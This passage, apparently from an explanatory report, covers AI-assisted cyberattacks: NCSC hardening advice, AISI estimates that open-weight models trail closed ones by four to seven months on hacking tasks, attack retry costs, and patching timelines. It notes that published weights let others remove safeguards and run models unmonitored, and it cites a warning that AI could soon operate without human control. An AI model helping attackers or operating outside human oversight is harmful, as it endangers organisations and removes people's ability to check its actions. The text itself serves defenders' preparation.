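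These tools mostly don't need long chains of steps. According to the NCSC, they exploit weak interfaces, default or leaked passwords and misconfigurations rather than new vulnerabilities. The agency's annual review traced 88% of incidents at large organisations to four entry routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and remote services (reported in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*). For many organisations, then, closing the easy routes matters more than preparing for an agent that can take over a hardened network.

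The NCSC's December advice, which followed the Zero Energy results, fits that reading. Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine report that the agency told organisations to:

- take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, put the rest behind identity checks or a private network, and keep track of who owns each one
- fix vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours, not days
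- monitor continuously for signs of compromise
- be able to isolate and recover a system while critical services keep running
- replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and meanwhile assume that an attacker may already be in them
- use passkeys where possible, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse the response to an incident.

Haigh, who wrote the advice, acknowledges that it isn't new but says it has become more urgent. The evidence supports some items better than others. AISI's cloud exercise and the AI contests both support monitoring and separation. Patching within hours has a clear purpose, but it conflicts with the care needed to avoid regressions, and most organisations take far longer.

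The NCSC's earlier guidance on a coming "patch wave" eases the conflict a little. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports that the agency tells teams to start with internet-facing systems and work inwards, and to turn on automatic updates that don't interrupt the service. Isolating a vulnerable system also helps, because it gives the team time to test the patch. Some organisations will have to cut off systems like the warehouse scanners before they have a replacement.

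### Four to seven months to prepare

How much time defenders have to prepare depends partly on when anyone can use their own hardware to run a model that is strong at cyberattacks. Companies that keep a model's weights private can monitor its users, refuse requests and ban accounts. Once a developer publishes the weights, others can remove the safeguards and run copies without being monitored, and nobody can recall the weights.

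In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI calls this gap preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use them before attackers get similar models without safeguards. The 4-month estimate comes from GLM-5.2's results on isolated tasks, and the 7-month estimate comes from its weaker results on The Last Ones.

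The shrinking time gap doesn't necessarily mean that open models are catching up in ability, because the frontier is also advancing faster. Over the same period, AISI's estimate of how long the frontier's time horizon takes to double fell from eight months to 4.7. On those figures, the best closed models could do tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the best open ones in 2025, and about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long in 2026.

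Open models also cost less to retry. At list prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help little on a long attack, since V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they help a lot when the target is a default password.

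AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found in a joint test that the open-weight Kimi K3 trailed the leading US closed models. Using a lag of four to six months, the NCSC expects open models comparable to the Astra models "during 2027". If AISI's range holds, they would arrive between January and early April, counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September. The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

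Defenders' head start is incomplete. Criminals already run automated attack tools with open models, or with access to closed ones bought from illegal resellers. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, said that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos Preview's discoveries with cheap open-weight models, and that it was "no longer safe" to assume hostile actors trail by many months. Reproducing a known discovery is usually easier than making it. Still, if models near the frontier scan code about equally well, as the government hackathons suggested, defenders may have little lead left in finding single flaws. Attackers' lag matters more for long attacks that an agent has to plan and finish alone.

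The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months together, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though some of the rise may come from victims who now look for AI involvement. An organisation that installs a fix in 60 to 90 days can do so at least once before open models reach today's frontier. One that needs 491 days, or about 16 months, would finish after open models had caught up with that frontier and probably passed it.
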